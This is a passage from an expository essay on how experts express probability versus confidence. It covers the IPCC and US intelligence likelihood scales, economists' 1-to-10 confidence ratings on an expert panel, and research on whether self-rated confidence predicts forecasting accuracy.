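A good reply to all this is that you need only a single probability to make a decision. Suppose someone offers you a ticket that pays $10 if the next toss is heads. The ticket is worth $5 on average whichever coin they toss, because your chance of winning is one half in either case, however you arrived at that probability.

This seems right for one-off bets. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser made the case in a 2015 article about the search for Osama bin Laden, *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*. In the spring of 2011, American officials gave estimates from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that one can always condense such a range into a single number, which is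 clearer and loses nothing that matters for the choice. They think a statement of confidence is most useful to a decision maker when it indicates how far new information might shift the probability.

Not everyone accepts the reply, even for one-off bets. Many people would rather bet on the tested coin. Daniel Ellsberg made this preference famous in 1961 with urns of colored balls, similar to a pair Keynes had described forty years earlier. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether the preference is a mistake.

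The reply fails when you could learn more before deciding. Suppose you can bet $10 at even odds on either side of a coin, and you may watch one toss first. With the untested coin, betting on whichever side came up wins two times in three, for an average gain of $3.33. With the tested coin, the same strategy wins about 50.05 percent of the time, for an average gain of about a cent. Watching one toss is worth over three hundred times as much with the untested coin, though the probability of heads started at one half for both.

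Savage could have worked out both values from his own beliefs, since he had the whole distribution. The problem arises when he tells someone else only that the probability is one half. A city official who hears that economists are "uncertain" about the traffic effects of a toll would want to know whether a trial would help. If nobody has good estimates, as Hoxby wrote about the tolls in New York, a few months of traffic counts could change economists' minds. If forty good studies pointed in different directions, one more probably wouldn't change them.

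A single probability also isn't enough for combining opinions. One friend might have seen a coin land once, on heads, and put the chance of heads at 0.67, while another has seen it land a thousand times and puts it at 0.5. You should give the second estimate almost all the weight, but you can't tell that from the two probabilities.

The panel's rating may not measure the weight of the evidence. Hoxby gave the highest available rating, 10, when there was hardly any evidence.

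### Two official systems

Some organizations ask their experts to report the two quantities separately. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate change research for governments. Its *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for likelihood and another for confidence. The likelihood scale attaches words to ranges of probability. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the evidence for a finding (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and on the degree of agreement. The guidance explicitly rules out interpreting confidence as a probability.

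The IPCC's previous guidance, from 2005, did attach numbers to confidence levels, and "medium confidence" meant about a 5 in 10 chance of being correct. On that scale, a prediction of heads would have been rated the same for a coin that many tests had shown to be fair and for an untested one.

The American intelligence agencies have a similar system. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015, sets the standards for written analysis. It also attaches words to probabilities:

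| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

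The two systems can use different words for the same probability. A climate scientist would call an event with a 60 percent chance "about as likely as not", while an intelligence analyst would call it "likely". The intelligence system's middle category is also much narrower, so analysts more often have to say whether an event is likely or unlikely.

Analysts who state their confidence use "high", "moderate" or "low", and the level is meant to describe the basis for the judgment, such as the quality of the sources. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We assess with high confidence that an attack is unlikely", because readers might confuse the two.

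The IPCC's rules address the problem with the panel's "uncertain". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase is for cases like the tested coin, where someone has worked out that the probability is near one half. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and give neither a probability nor a confidence level. When a quantity could be positive or negative, they should describe the conditions under which each would happen. Stock did more or less this in his comment on home insurance, where his answer depended on whether California also capped prices.

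Answering "uncertain" with a confidence of 9 would also make sense by these rules, because an author team can have high confidence that something is about as likely as not. Under the guidance, authors should state a probability for an event only when their confidence is high or very high, and they may then leave out the confidence level.

The IPCC usually gives a finding either a likelihood or a confidence level, so a reader who sees "low confidence" doesn't learn how probable the finding is. The confidence scale also isn't a pure measure of weight in Keynes's sense, because it depends partly on agreement. Forty good studies that split evenly have a lot of weight, but the IPCC would describe them as robust evidence with low agreement, which lowers confidence.

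The 2010 guidance has lasted a long time. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes that the IPCC hadn't updated it despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's methods, describes the same two scales as the ones in use. The next set of reports isn't out yet, and experts were due to review the first draft of the physical science volume from August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

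### Undecided, or low confidence?

The American assessments of where COVID-19 came from show how the intelligence scale works when the evidence is poor. In August 2021 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published a summary of the agencies' views. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates their joint assessments, judged with low confidence that the first human infection most likely came from an animal. One agency, later identified as the FBI, judged with moderate confidence that it most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three others couldn't settle on either explanation.

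The agencies had largely the same information and, according to the summary, differed mostly in how they weighed the intelligence reports and the scientific papers. So a "low confidence" agency and an undecided one may have held very similar views. If one thought the chance of an animal origin was 60 percent and the other 52 percent, the first would have had a conclusion to report and the second might not have. Two panelists' views may also be close when Stock disagrees with a confidence of 3 and Samuelson is uncertain with a confidence of 1.

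"Undecided" also covered several opinions. Within the three undecided agencies, some analysts favored an animal origin, some favored a laboratory origin, and some thought the two were equally likely. The summary did not distinguish an agency whose analysts disagree from one whose analysts all think the two origins are equally likely.

The CIA was one of the undecided agencies in 2023. In January 2025 it announced, with low confidence, that it thought a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible. According to news reports, the change came from re-examining existing intelligence. If so, the weight of evidence hardly changed, but the analysts' judgment of its balance moved slightly past the middle, which changed the agency's headline answer from "don't know" to "lab leak".

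Despite its "low confidence," the CIA must have thought the probability was above one half, because it called that origin more likely, but nobody outside the agency can tell whether it meant 55 percent or 75. In March 2025 German newspapers reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service had in 2020 put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 percent. That estimate gives a much clearer probability, but on its own it doesn't show how much evidence the service had or how easily another document could have changed the estimate.

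### Whether professionals keep the two apart

In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested whether people can use these distinctions when someone explains them. They split confidence into three parts: the reliability of the available evidence, the range of reasonable opinion (how far sensible people could differ about the probability), and responsiveness (how much the probability might change with new information). The two coins differ in responsiveness.

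In one experiment, researchers asked national security professionals to evaluate high-stakes decisions and varied the information they gave them about each of the three parts of confidence. Each part affected the professionals' judgments differently, which suggests that they didn't treat confidence as one vague quantity or as another word for probability. In a second experiment, people with little experience of judging uncertainty made political forecasts and could also consistently tell the three parts apart.

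This is encouraging, but it is evidence about what people can do with clear definitions in front of them. It doesn't show that analysts keep confidence and probability apart in their daily work, where a deadline may be close and "confidence" already has an everyday meaning. The economists on the panel should be at least as good with such concepts as the people in the second experiment, but they get a single scale from 1 to 10. An economist who wants to report that the evidence is reliable, that her colleagues could reasonably disagree, and that one good study would change her mind has to fit all of this into one number or write it in the comment box.

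## How economists use a 1-to-10 confidence scale

An economist who has to fit everything into one number will settle on some way of doing it, and the published votes show what the panel's members do on average. The writer of pstblog, a small data blog, tabulated 7,024 votes by members of the American panel on about 200 statements:

| Vote | Number of votes | Mean confidence | Median confidence | Standard deviation |
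|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1,347 | 8.2 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Agree | 2,902 | 5.6 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Uncertain | 1,469 | 4.3 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Disagree | 992 | 5.5 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Strongly disagree | 314 | 7.8 | 8 | 1.9 |

Confidence is lowest among experts who answer "uncertain" and rises by almost the same amount toward either end of the range of answers. Ratings also vary most for "uncertain", as measured by their standard deviation. The blog's averages are close to the 4.6 and 8.0 that Sievertsen and Smith found with the European panel's votes included.

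By the blog's figures, differences between the five possible votes account for about 29 percent of the variance in economists' confidence ratings. The other 71 percent is variation among economists who gave the same answer.

### Testing the readings

At least half of the 1,469 "uncertain" votes came with a confidence rating of 5 or more, whereas all of them would have been rated 1 if the scale measured strength of opinion. Some panelists may still be inclined to give a lower rating when they vote "uncertain". The blogger suggests that the average rating for these votes is low because it's "weird" to say you are "confidently uncertain".

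Confidence ratings beside "uncertain" are low on average, but they vary more than the ratings beside any other vote. If the rating measured precision, they would be low and close together, with few high numbers. Part of the difference in spread comes from the scale, which stops at 10. Strong votes average about 8, so their ratings have little room to vary upward. "Agree" is a fairer comparison because its average is near the middle of the scale. Its variance is 4.2, against 5.8 for "uncertain".

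An economist can be entirely sure that a question is open. So if the scale measures confidence in one's view, that alone doesn't explain why the average rating for "uncertain" is more than a point below the average for "agree". The gap would make sense if economists are seldom sure that a question is open, which may be true.

The average and spread of the ratings are both consistent with economists rating how well they know the topic. An economist who hasn't followed the research might answer "uncertain" with a confidence of 2, while one who has read all of it and found it inconclusive might give an 8. A mix of the two would produce a wide spread, and a low average if the well-read are a minority.

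The same spread could come from economists who each use the scale consistently but in different ways, as Samuelson did with his 1s and Banerjee with his 4s to 6s. Pooling their ratings produces a wide spread even though neither man's varied much. Panelists' comments would help tell these possibilities apart, but according to Sievertsen and Smith, panelists leave comments on only 43 percent of their "uncertain" votes.

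### The same dip on other scales

Some of the pattern may have little to do with economics. Neuroscientists who study how people value things have found that confidence rises toward both ends of a rating scale. *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a study of people accepting or rejecting offers, uses a formula from Lebreton and colleagues in which confidence equals the square of the value a person puts on an offer. A neutral offer, valued at 0, has a confidence of 0, and offers valued at −2 and 2 both have a confidence of 4. The researchers did not ask participants how confident they felt, so the formula is an assumption in that study. In *Considering What We Know and What We Don't Know*, participants rated their confidence in their own ratings of various items, and their confidence followed the same U shape.

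If we score the panel's votes from −2 to 2, the formula implies that the confidence gap between strong and "uncertain" votes should be four times the gap between mild and "uncertain" votes. If confidence rose in a straight line from the middle, it would be twice as large. In the blog's data, confidence averages 1.2 points above "uncertain" for mild votes and 3.8 points above it for strong votes, a ratio of about three, which falls between the two predictions.

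People tend to report less confidence in middling ratings, even when rating how much they like something, where lack of evidence is hardly an issue. The low average confidence of 4.3 among economists who answer "uncertain" could therefore partly reflect this general habit and partly their view of the research, which makes it less informative than it looks.

### The state of the evidence

In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) sorted the panel's first 80 questions by how much academic work existed on each. Compared with having no literature, a large literature cut the share of "uncertain" answers by about 25 percentage points, which is as large as the average share. A literature of a few publications cut it by only about 5 points. Confidence on the 1-to-10 scale rose by 1.1 points with a large literature and 0.2 with a small one. Gordon and Dahl sorted the questions by their own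 judgment, and others might have drawn the lines elsewhere, but the effect is too big for that to matter much.

This rise in confidence is what we would expect if the ratings measured the weight of evidence. But it isn't conclusive, because a large literature usually also brings economists closer to agreement, which gives them good reason to feel surer of their views. Some of the rise also comes from fewer economists voting "uncertain". In the blog's data, the average confidence for other votes is 6.3, so moving a quarter of all votes out of "uncertain" would raise average confidence by about half a point even if economists rated each kind of vote as before. A better test would compare questions with large, one-sided literatures to questions with large, evenly split ones, but Gordon and Dahl recorded only the size of the literature.

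Kozlowski and Van Gunten measured how much panelists disagreed on each question, using 8,425 answers from 49 economists. They found that confidence falls by about 2.8 points between a unanimous question and the most divided one, a large drop on a 10-point scale. They take this as a sign that economists mostly adjust their confidence to the state of the debate. However, they measure disagreement as the spread of votes on a scale from "disagree" through "uncertain" to "agree". If half the panel agrees and half is uncertain, that counts as disagreement, and the uncertain half will lower the average confidence. Part of the link between disagreement and lower confidence therefore comes from how they measure disagreement.

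Gordon and Dahl combined "no opinion" with "uncertain" because the two had very similar correlations with everything else they measured. They treated not answering separately. It was related to an economist's age and gender but not to the question, so they concluded that people who don't answer are mostly just busy.

Kozlowski and Van Gunten tested the same thing on three times as many questions and came to the opposite conclusion. In their data, "no opinion" resembled neither "uncertain" nor a low rating. The comments suggested that panelists chose "no opinion" when they knew nothing about a topic, and that "uncertain" more often reflected mixed or complicated views. This roughly matches the distinction the blogger at Adam Smith, Esq. drew when the panel was new.

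The two results may be compatible. Economists probably give both answers more often when there is little research on a question, while ideology, which interested Kozlowski and Van Gunten, affects only one of the answers. It seems safer to keep the two apart when studying the confidence ratings, since only "uncertain" comes with a rating.

### Habits of individual economists

People often have a *response style*, a habitual way of using a scale whatever the question. One person rarely goes above 6, while another starts at 7. Kozlowski and Van Gunten's models allow us to estimate how much this matters on the panel, because they split each rating into a part that belongs to the person, a part that belongs to the question, and a remainder. They did the same for the choice of "uncertain". Their simplest models, which adjust only for ideology, imply these shares of the leftover variance:

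| | Person | Question | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating | 16% | 10% | 73% |
| Choosing "uncertain" | 2% | 11% | 87% |

Whether an economist answers "uncertain" depends about five times as much on the question as on the economist. The confidence rating, however, depends about one and a half times as much on the economist as on the question. So it is fairly reasonable to infer something about a question when many panelists answer "uncertain", but a rating of 4 or 8 needs to be compared with the same economist's other ratings.

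Economists differ in how high they tend to rate their confidence, with a standard deviation of about one point. On the same question, an economist one standard deviation above the average tends to give a rating two points higher than an economist one standard deviation below it. Kozlowski and Van Gunten adjusted for party ties, type of department, gender and years since the doctorate, but the differences between people remained as large as before. When they adjusted for how much the panel disagreed on each question, the standard deviation between questions fell from 0.78 to 0.49.

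The high raters may simply know more, in which case "style" is the wrong word. Sievertsen and Smith found weak evidence against this using each economist's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a person's papers have at least *h* citations each. Panelists' ratings were about 0.4 points lower for each additional 20 points of h-index, after adjusting for total citations, career stage and university. But citations are a poor guide to how broadly someone reads, so the question remains open.

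Training might also affect how economists use the scale. In Gordon and Dahl's data, economists with doctorates from Chicago and MIT rated their confidence about 1.5 and 1.3 points higher, respectively, than those with doctorates from Berkeley. But in the pstblog figures, which group economists by current employer, the Chicago faculty have the lowest average of the seven universities, 5.6, and the widest spread. Each group has only a handful of people, so one or two unusual raters could produce either result.

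Most of the variance in the ratings is specific to one economist on one question. This remainder includes noise and any effect of the vote itself, which the models don't use to predict the rating.

### Expertise and ideology

Expertise may explain part of the remainder, because an economist is an expert on some questions and not on others. Kozlowski and Van Gunten counted economists as experts on questions in their main field. Expertise added about 0.9 points to the confidence rating but had no clear effect on whether the economist answered "uncertain". Gordon and Dahl's earlier data gave similar results. Experts were about 0.7 points more confident, and they answered "uncertain" less often in only one of three models, by about 3 percentage points.

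This is probably the best evidence that many panelists rate their confidence in their knowledge of the topic. An expert who knows that the research on a question is inconclusive will still answer "uncertain", but she knows that research better than an outsider does and can give a higher number. Comparing the confidence of experts and non-experts who voted "uncertain" would be a more direct test, but neither paper does this.

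Kozlowski and Van Gunten measured ideology using principal components analysis, which finds the dimension along which people's answers differ most. That dimension ran from support for government intervention to support for free markets, with every panelist tied to Republican administrations or conservative think tanks on one side and every panelist tied to Democratic administrations on the other. The researchers scored each economist by distance from the center, in either direction, and each question by how closely its votes followed this divide. Questions about the minimum wage and the car industry bailout scored high, and a question about measuring well-being in poor countries scored low.

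In general, strongly ideological economists were no more confident than others. But on the most ideological fifth of the questions, the most ideological fifth of economists rated their confidence 1.2 points higher than the least ideological fifth did, a bigger difference than expertise makes. The effect appeared at both ends of the ideological range. On a question about school vouchers, an economist who leaned toward free markets answered "strongly agree" and one who leaned toward intervention answered "disagree", both with a confidence of 10. The researchers' explanation is that ideology simplifies a question, because someone who considers only competition, or only inequality, has no opposing concern to weigh.

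In the models, a strongly ideological economist has less than a 5 percent chance of answering "uncertain" on the most ideological question, compared with about 20 percent for a non-ideological economist. On questions far from the ideological divide, ideological economists were slightly more likely to answer "uncertain".

These results call for some caution because the researchers built the ideology scores from the votes. An economist who often answers "uncertain" on the minimum wage, bank regulation and bailouts will usually score near the center and count as non-ideological, so it isn't surprising that people far from the center seldom gave that answer. The finding about confidence is less affected, since the ratings didn't go into the scores and the researchers adjusted for how often each economist was uncertain overall. But "uncertain" votes tend to come with low ratings, so the scoring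 method probably inflates that result a little too.

### Men and women

Several studies report that women on the panel are less confident than men, but they disagree about where the gap occurs. In *Confidence Men?*, Sarsons and Xu (2021) used data from economists at top American universities and concluded that the gap came from questions outside a woman's own field. Women rated their confidence 0.22 points lower on average, according to passages quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics*. Men's ratings fell by 0.59 points when they answered questions outside their primary field, and women's fell by significantly more. The result didn't change when the researchers controlled for the breadth of each economist's expertise.

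Using both panels and more questions, Sievertsen and Smith estimated the gap between men's and women's confidence at 0.46 points and found it in women's own fields as well. The gap was largest on questions of basic theory when both the men and the women were experts. *The gender gap in expert voices* (Sievertsen and Smith, 2025), which used the same kind of data, again found that men were more willing to give an opinion in every field of economics, whether or not the topic was in their own.

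The studies may conflict partly because they define fields differently. Sarsons and Xu compare an economist's primary field with all others, while Sievertsen and Smith allow several fields per person, and their panelists have nearly two on average. A labor economist who also works on public finance may therefore count as an outsider on a tax question in the first study and as an expert in the second.

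A bigger difficulty is the small number of women. The American and European panels each had 11 when Sievertsen and Smith studied them. If individuals' average ratings vary by about a point for reasons other than gender, the difference between the averages of 22 women and 82 men would have a standard error of roughly a quarter of a point. The gap of 0.46 is then a bit less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, though it probably isn't. Sievertsen and Smith's margin of error is much smaller because it doesn't account for the similarity among one person's answers. Kozlowski and Van Gunten did account for this and found no gap among their 49 economists, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a gap of half a point.

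The gap between women's and men's confidence appears only when Sievertsen and Smith compare women with similar men who answered the same questions. Without these adjustments, women averaged 6.01 and men 5.99. The women on the panel are about seven years earlier in their careers than the men and have fewer citations.

Sievertsen and Smith found that men and women who answered "uncertain" rated their confidence similarly, as did men and women who strongly agreed or strongly disagreed. The gender gap of 0.39 points was among those who answered "agree" or "disagree". Women also answered "uncertain" more often than men, by 4.5 percentage points.

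The researchers reweighted the votes as though the panel were 80 percent women and 20 percent men. The number of questions on which "uncertain" was the most common answer rose from 47 to 75 out of 396, but the panel switched between "agree" and "disagree" on only three. So a panel mostly of women like the current female members would appear less sure while holding nearly the same opinions. This result extrapolates from 22 people, and women who joined a more balanced panel might vote differently.

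### Confidence stated for effect

People may not always report the confidence they feel. Samahita and Zanella studied a possible example in *Strategic Confidence?*. Reviewers for the Irish Economic Association's annual conference rate each submission and their own confidence "within the knowledge area", from 1 to 5. Each confidence level has a written definition, and a 5 means that the reviewer is an expert in the field. The researchers found that women reported more confidence than men in 853 reviews between 2017 and 2023.

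Most of the difference came from papers outside the reviewers' own fields, where Sarsons and Xu had found women on the economics panel less confident. It was also larger when the reviewer was less familiar with the organizers. The researchers think women expected the organizers to doubt their expertise and raised their ratings to make up for it. Women had some reason to expect this, because the organizers followed men's recommendations more closely on borderline papers, although women's scores were, if anything, better at predicting a paper's citations.

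Nobody asked the reviewers about their motives, so the strategy is an inference from the pattern. If that inference is right, defining a scale clearly doesn't guarantee that people will use it as defined.

The economics panel has a much larger audience than a few conference organizers, and panelists may use a 10 to emphasize a vote or a 1 to distance themselves from it in advance. Sievertsen and Smith found a possible reward for high ratings among the 42 panelists who were on Twitter. Men whose average rating was one point higher had nearly three times as many followers, while the difference for women was small. They call this evidence tentative, and famous men may be both more confident and more widely followed.

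Panelists can easily learn what a normal confidence rating is. The Kent Clark Center's page for the Chicago macroeconomist Robert Shimer, for instance, lists each of his votes and ratings beside the panel's median vote and median confidence. Sievertsen and Smith found that the gap in confidence between men and women stayed about the same across panelists' first 50 questions, their next 50 and the 50 after that, although one might expect ratings to drift toward the middle after a few years of seeing these comparisons.

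### Who votes, and on what

The panel's hand-picked members also agreed to give their opinions in public. Economists who dislike doing so presumably decline to join, and they may well be the ones who would answer "uncertain" most often or rate their confidence lowest. The panel's averages may therefore overstate how confident economists in general are.

The choice of questions also affects the averages. Kozlowski and Van Gunten note that the center seems to have included some statements to display consensus, such as points of basic theory that hardly any economist would dispute. Adding more of these would raise average confidence and lower the share of "uncertain" answers even if the economists themselves didn't change. Gordon and Dahl write that in the early years the organizers usually sent panelists a draft of each question so they could object to the wording. If that practice was still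 in use, complaints like Thaler's and Greenstone's remained despite it.

None of these researchers compared the votes with what later happened. Kozlowski and Van Gunten's title asks whether economists are overconfident, and Gordon and Dahl attribute men's lack of caution partly to an "expert bias" toward too much certainty. Sievertsen and Smith think women "calibrate" better because women's use of "uncertain" follows the other panelists' more closely, but the other panelists could be wrong. Sarsons and Xu (2015) are more careful and say that their data can't show who has the right amount of confidence. That would require checking the votes against the truth, but by Sievertsen and Smith's count, 40 percent of the panel's questions depend on a value judgment and may have no right answer.

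## Whether self-rated confidence tracks accuracy

No later event can show that "uncertain" was the right answer to a question. The closest answer we can score is a probability of 0.5, which always gets a Brier score of 0.25.

### Scoring a forecast of 0.5

Suppose two economists both see a 0.5 chance that a new toll will increase traffic in the neighboring streets. One has studied tolls for years and rates her confidence 9, while the other has never thought about them and rates his 2. They will get the same accuracy score whatever happens, so a single outcome can't show whether either confidence rating was justified.

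Checking many 0.5 forecasts together helps a little. If someone gives a 0.5 chance to 100 unrelated claims, between 40 and 60 should turn out true about 96 percent of the time. If 75 do, the forecaster was missing something. But someone who knows nothing can also pass this test. If a coin toss decides whether to reverse each claim, so that "traffic will increase" may become "traffic won't increase", about half of the resulting claims will be true, and someone who always answers 0.5 will look well calibrated.

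To test an expert's confidence in her answers of 0.5, we need a way to distinguish an informed 0.5 from an ignorant one. One option is to look at how other people did with the same evidence. If colleagues who had read the same studies gave 0.9 to most of the claims that came true and 0.1 to most of the others, the evidence wasn't balanced, and she was wrong to be so confident that it was.

Sets of related outcomes would also let researchers test whether self-rated confidence tracks accuracy. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair and someone who finds every long-run share of heads equally plausible both give heads a 50 percent chance on any single toss. But the first person gives a chance of about 66 percent to getting four, five or six heads in ten tosses, while the second gives it only 27 percent. Few survey questions come in sets like this.

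The most practical solution is to ask for a range. An economist might say she is 80 percent sure that the toll will change traffic in the neighboring streets by between −5 and +5 percent. She would presumably answer "uncertain" if asked whether traffic will increase, but her range also shows how much she claims to know, and traffic counts can prove it wrong. If she gives many such ranges, about eight in ten should contain the true value. She could cheat by giving eight very wide ranges and two very narrow ones, so researchers usually also score how narrow the ranges are.

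### Comparing people and comparing answers

People who ask whether confidence tracks accuracy may want to know whether confident people are right more often than others, or whether one person is right more often when she feels more confident. The answers can differ. Suppose Ana rates all her answers 8 or 9, and she is right 60 percent of the time when she gives an 8 and 70 percent when she gives a 9. Ben rates all his answers 3 or 4, and he is right 70 percent of the time when he gives a 3 and 80 percent when he gives a 4. Each is more accurate when more confident, but Ben is more accurate than Ana overall, even though his ratings are lower.

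Someone who reads only Ana's votes can use her ratings to decide which votes to trust. But someone who compares Ana's 8 with Ben's 4 on the same statement will trust the wrong person. The Clark Center's weighted chart compares people this way on every statement, so it matters a lot whether confident people are generally more accurate.

### Political forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over many years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that the experts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. The gap was over 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own specialties and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them. Some of that difference must come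 from the time horizon, since the distant future is harder to predict. Still, people forecasting outside their field were no less accurate than the specialists.

Tetlock found that experts who advised governments and spoke to the media more often were more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. Experts' ratings of how relevant their expertise was had a correlation of only 0.09 with calibration, which could easily be chance. Tetlock's experts had no reward for accuracy and no prompt feedback. The panel's economists are probably better at thinking about probabilities, but nobody scores their votes either.

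Moore and colleagues studied forecasters who did get feedback. They belonged to the Good Judgment Project, a team in a tournament started in 2011 by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Over three years, 2,860 people made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. Forecasters gave a probability to every possible outcome and could revise their forecasts at any time. The researchers used the highest probability in each forecast as the measure of confidence.

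On average, forecasters were 65.4 percent confident and right 63.3 percent of the time. Confidence and accuracy were close at most levels of confidence, but not at the very top. Forecasts made with 95 percent confidence came true 90 percent of the time, and those made with complete certainty only 84 percent. An hour of training in probability beforehand cut the average overconfidence of people working alone from 4.3 points to 2.0.

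Forecasters also rated themselves from 1 to 5 on each question, on a scale whose wording changed every year. In the first year it ran from "uninformed" to "complete expert". In the second, people placed themselves in one of five equal groups relative to everyone else answering the question. In the third, they rated their confidence in the forecast from "not at all" to "extremely", which is very close to the economics panel's question. None of the three ratings was strongly related to calibration, accuracy or Brier scores, even though the probabilities the same people gave on the same questions were informative.

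The forecasters who rated themselves highly didn't have noticeably better Brier scores, which is partly what we should expect. Among well-calibrated forecasters, 70 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time whether they rest on a lot of evidence or a little, so a rating that measures the weight of evidence wouldn't help anyone predict which ones will come true. But people who know more should be able to give probabilities further from the middle without losing calibration, and that would improve their scores.

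The evidence is more encouraging when one person's answers are compared with each other, at least for probabilities. Individual forecasters gave different probabilities to different questions, and the outcomes matched. On a typical question, confidence and accuracy also rose together as the closing date approached. Moore and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to notice that they know more about a question than they did last month than to judge how much they know compared with others. Forecasters were not good at the second task. When they placed themselves in one of five equal groups, the average was 2.44, but it should have been 3.

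### Self-ratings and track records

In *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023), Atanasov and Himmelstein used data from the same project to test what distinguishes good forecasters. They randomly split the questions of each of 515 people who had worked alone into two halves, then checked whether a measure taken on one half predicted the person's errors on the other. Their version of the Brier score gives a 50 percent forecast 0.5 instead of 0.25, but this doesn't affect the correlations. A positive correlation with errors means that people who scored higher on the measure were less accurate.

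| Measure | Consistency between the two halves | Correlation with errors on the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Past errors | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Distance from the group's consensus | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average size of revisions | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.98 | −0.32 |
| Distance of first forecasts from even odds | 0.91 | −0.15 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.97 | 0.00 |

Self-rated expertise was almost perfectly consistent between the two halves of the questions but had no relationship with forecasting accuracy. We would see the same pattern if the ratings reflected only response style.

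People who made bolder first forecasts were slightly more accurate. To find confident forecasters, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend looking at how far people's probabilities are from the middle and ignoring how they rate their own expertise. A person's record was by far the best guide to accuracy, though it is less reliable over longer periods. The correlation between one season's results and the next was only about 0.45.

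The zero for self-ratings comes from comparing people's average ratings, so it can't show whether one person does better on the questions she rates 4 than on those she rates 2. A strong pattern of this kind should have shown up when Moore and colleagues looked at ratings question by question, though differences in how people use the scale would have blurred it. Most of the forecasters were educated amateurs, and specialists might be better judges of what they know.

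### Experts answering questions in their own field

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011, *Expert Status and Performance*) ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 experts in subjects such as public health, frog biology and weeds. Participants briefly described their careers, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would do. They then answered five to ten factual questions on their subject, to which the researchers knew the answers.

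The self-ratings correlated strongly with peer ratings (0.85), even in workshops where most people hadn't met before and had heard each other speak for only about a minute. But peer ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Their correlations with the size of people's errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 across the workshops, where a negative correlation means that highly rated experts made smaller errors. None was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the most accurate people is to test them.

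Burgman and colleagues' conclusion may be a bit too pessimistic. The workshops had only 13 to 25 people each, and in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. The average correlation across all six workshops, weighted by size, is about −0.18, so there may be a weak link in the expected direction, though it could still be mostly luck. They don't report how self-ratings compared with accuracy, but self-ratings are unlikely to have predicted it much better than peer ratings did, since the two were so similar.

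The workshops used a procedure that gives confidence a clearer meaning. For each quantity, experts gave their lowest realistic value, highest realistic value and best guess, then said how confident they were, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true value lay within their range. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* describes the more common three-step format, in which the bounds stand for fixed percentiles of the expert's beliefs, so experts have to fit a range to a confidence level someone else chose.

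In the four-step format, each expert may choose a different confidence level, so analysts convert the ranges to the same level before comparing them. For example, if an expert's best guess is 20 and she is 60 percent confident that the true value is between 10 and 30, her 80 percent range is about 5 to 35, assuming her beliefs follow a normal distribution.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of the procedure, with 21, 24 and 34 experts who estimated rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80 percent of the time did so 68.1 percent of the time, so the experts were still overconfident, but less so than in earlier studies. In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-step version probably reduced overconfidence more than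 the three-step one, although the estimate was imprecise.

In this procedure, an expert's 60 percent is the probability that the truth is between 10 and 30, so anyone can later check how often such ranges contained the truth. The panel's confidence rating can't be checked this way because it doesn't refer to a specific event. Asking for a range also distinguishes between economists who would both answer "uncertain", since one might say −1 to 1 percent and the other −20 to 20 percent.

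It is hard to tell from a résumé whose estimated ranges to trust. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, and their accuracy and calibration had no clear relationship with age, title or type of employer. However, people who had published at least one report or paper seemed better calibrated.

### Forecasts of experiments

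Forecasting the results of experiments is closer to what the economics panel does, because both involve judging causes and effects. An experiment has a comparison group, so researchers can estimate what would have happened without the treatment.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), forecasters' confidence predicted their accuracy to some extent, as did their effort. In the study, 208 academic experts forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 different financial and psychological incentives. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with this kind of experiment didn't predict accuracy. As a group, the experts were more accurate than students and an online sample, but no better at ranking the incentives from least to most effective.

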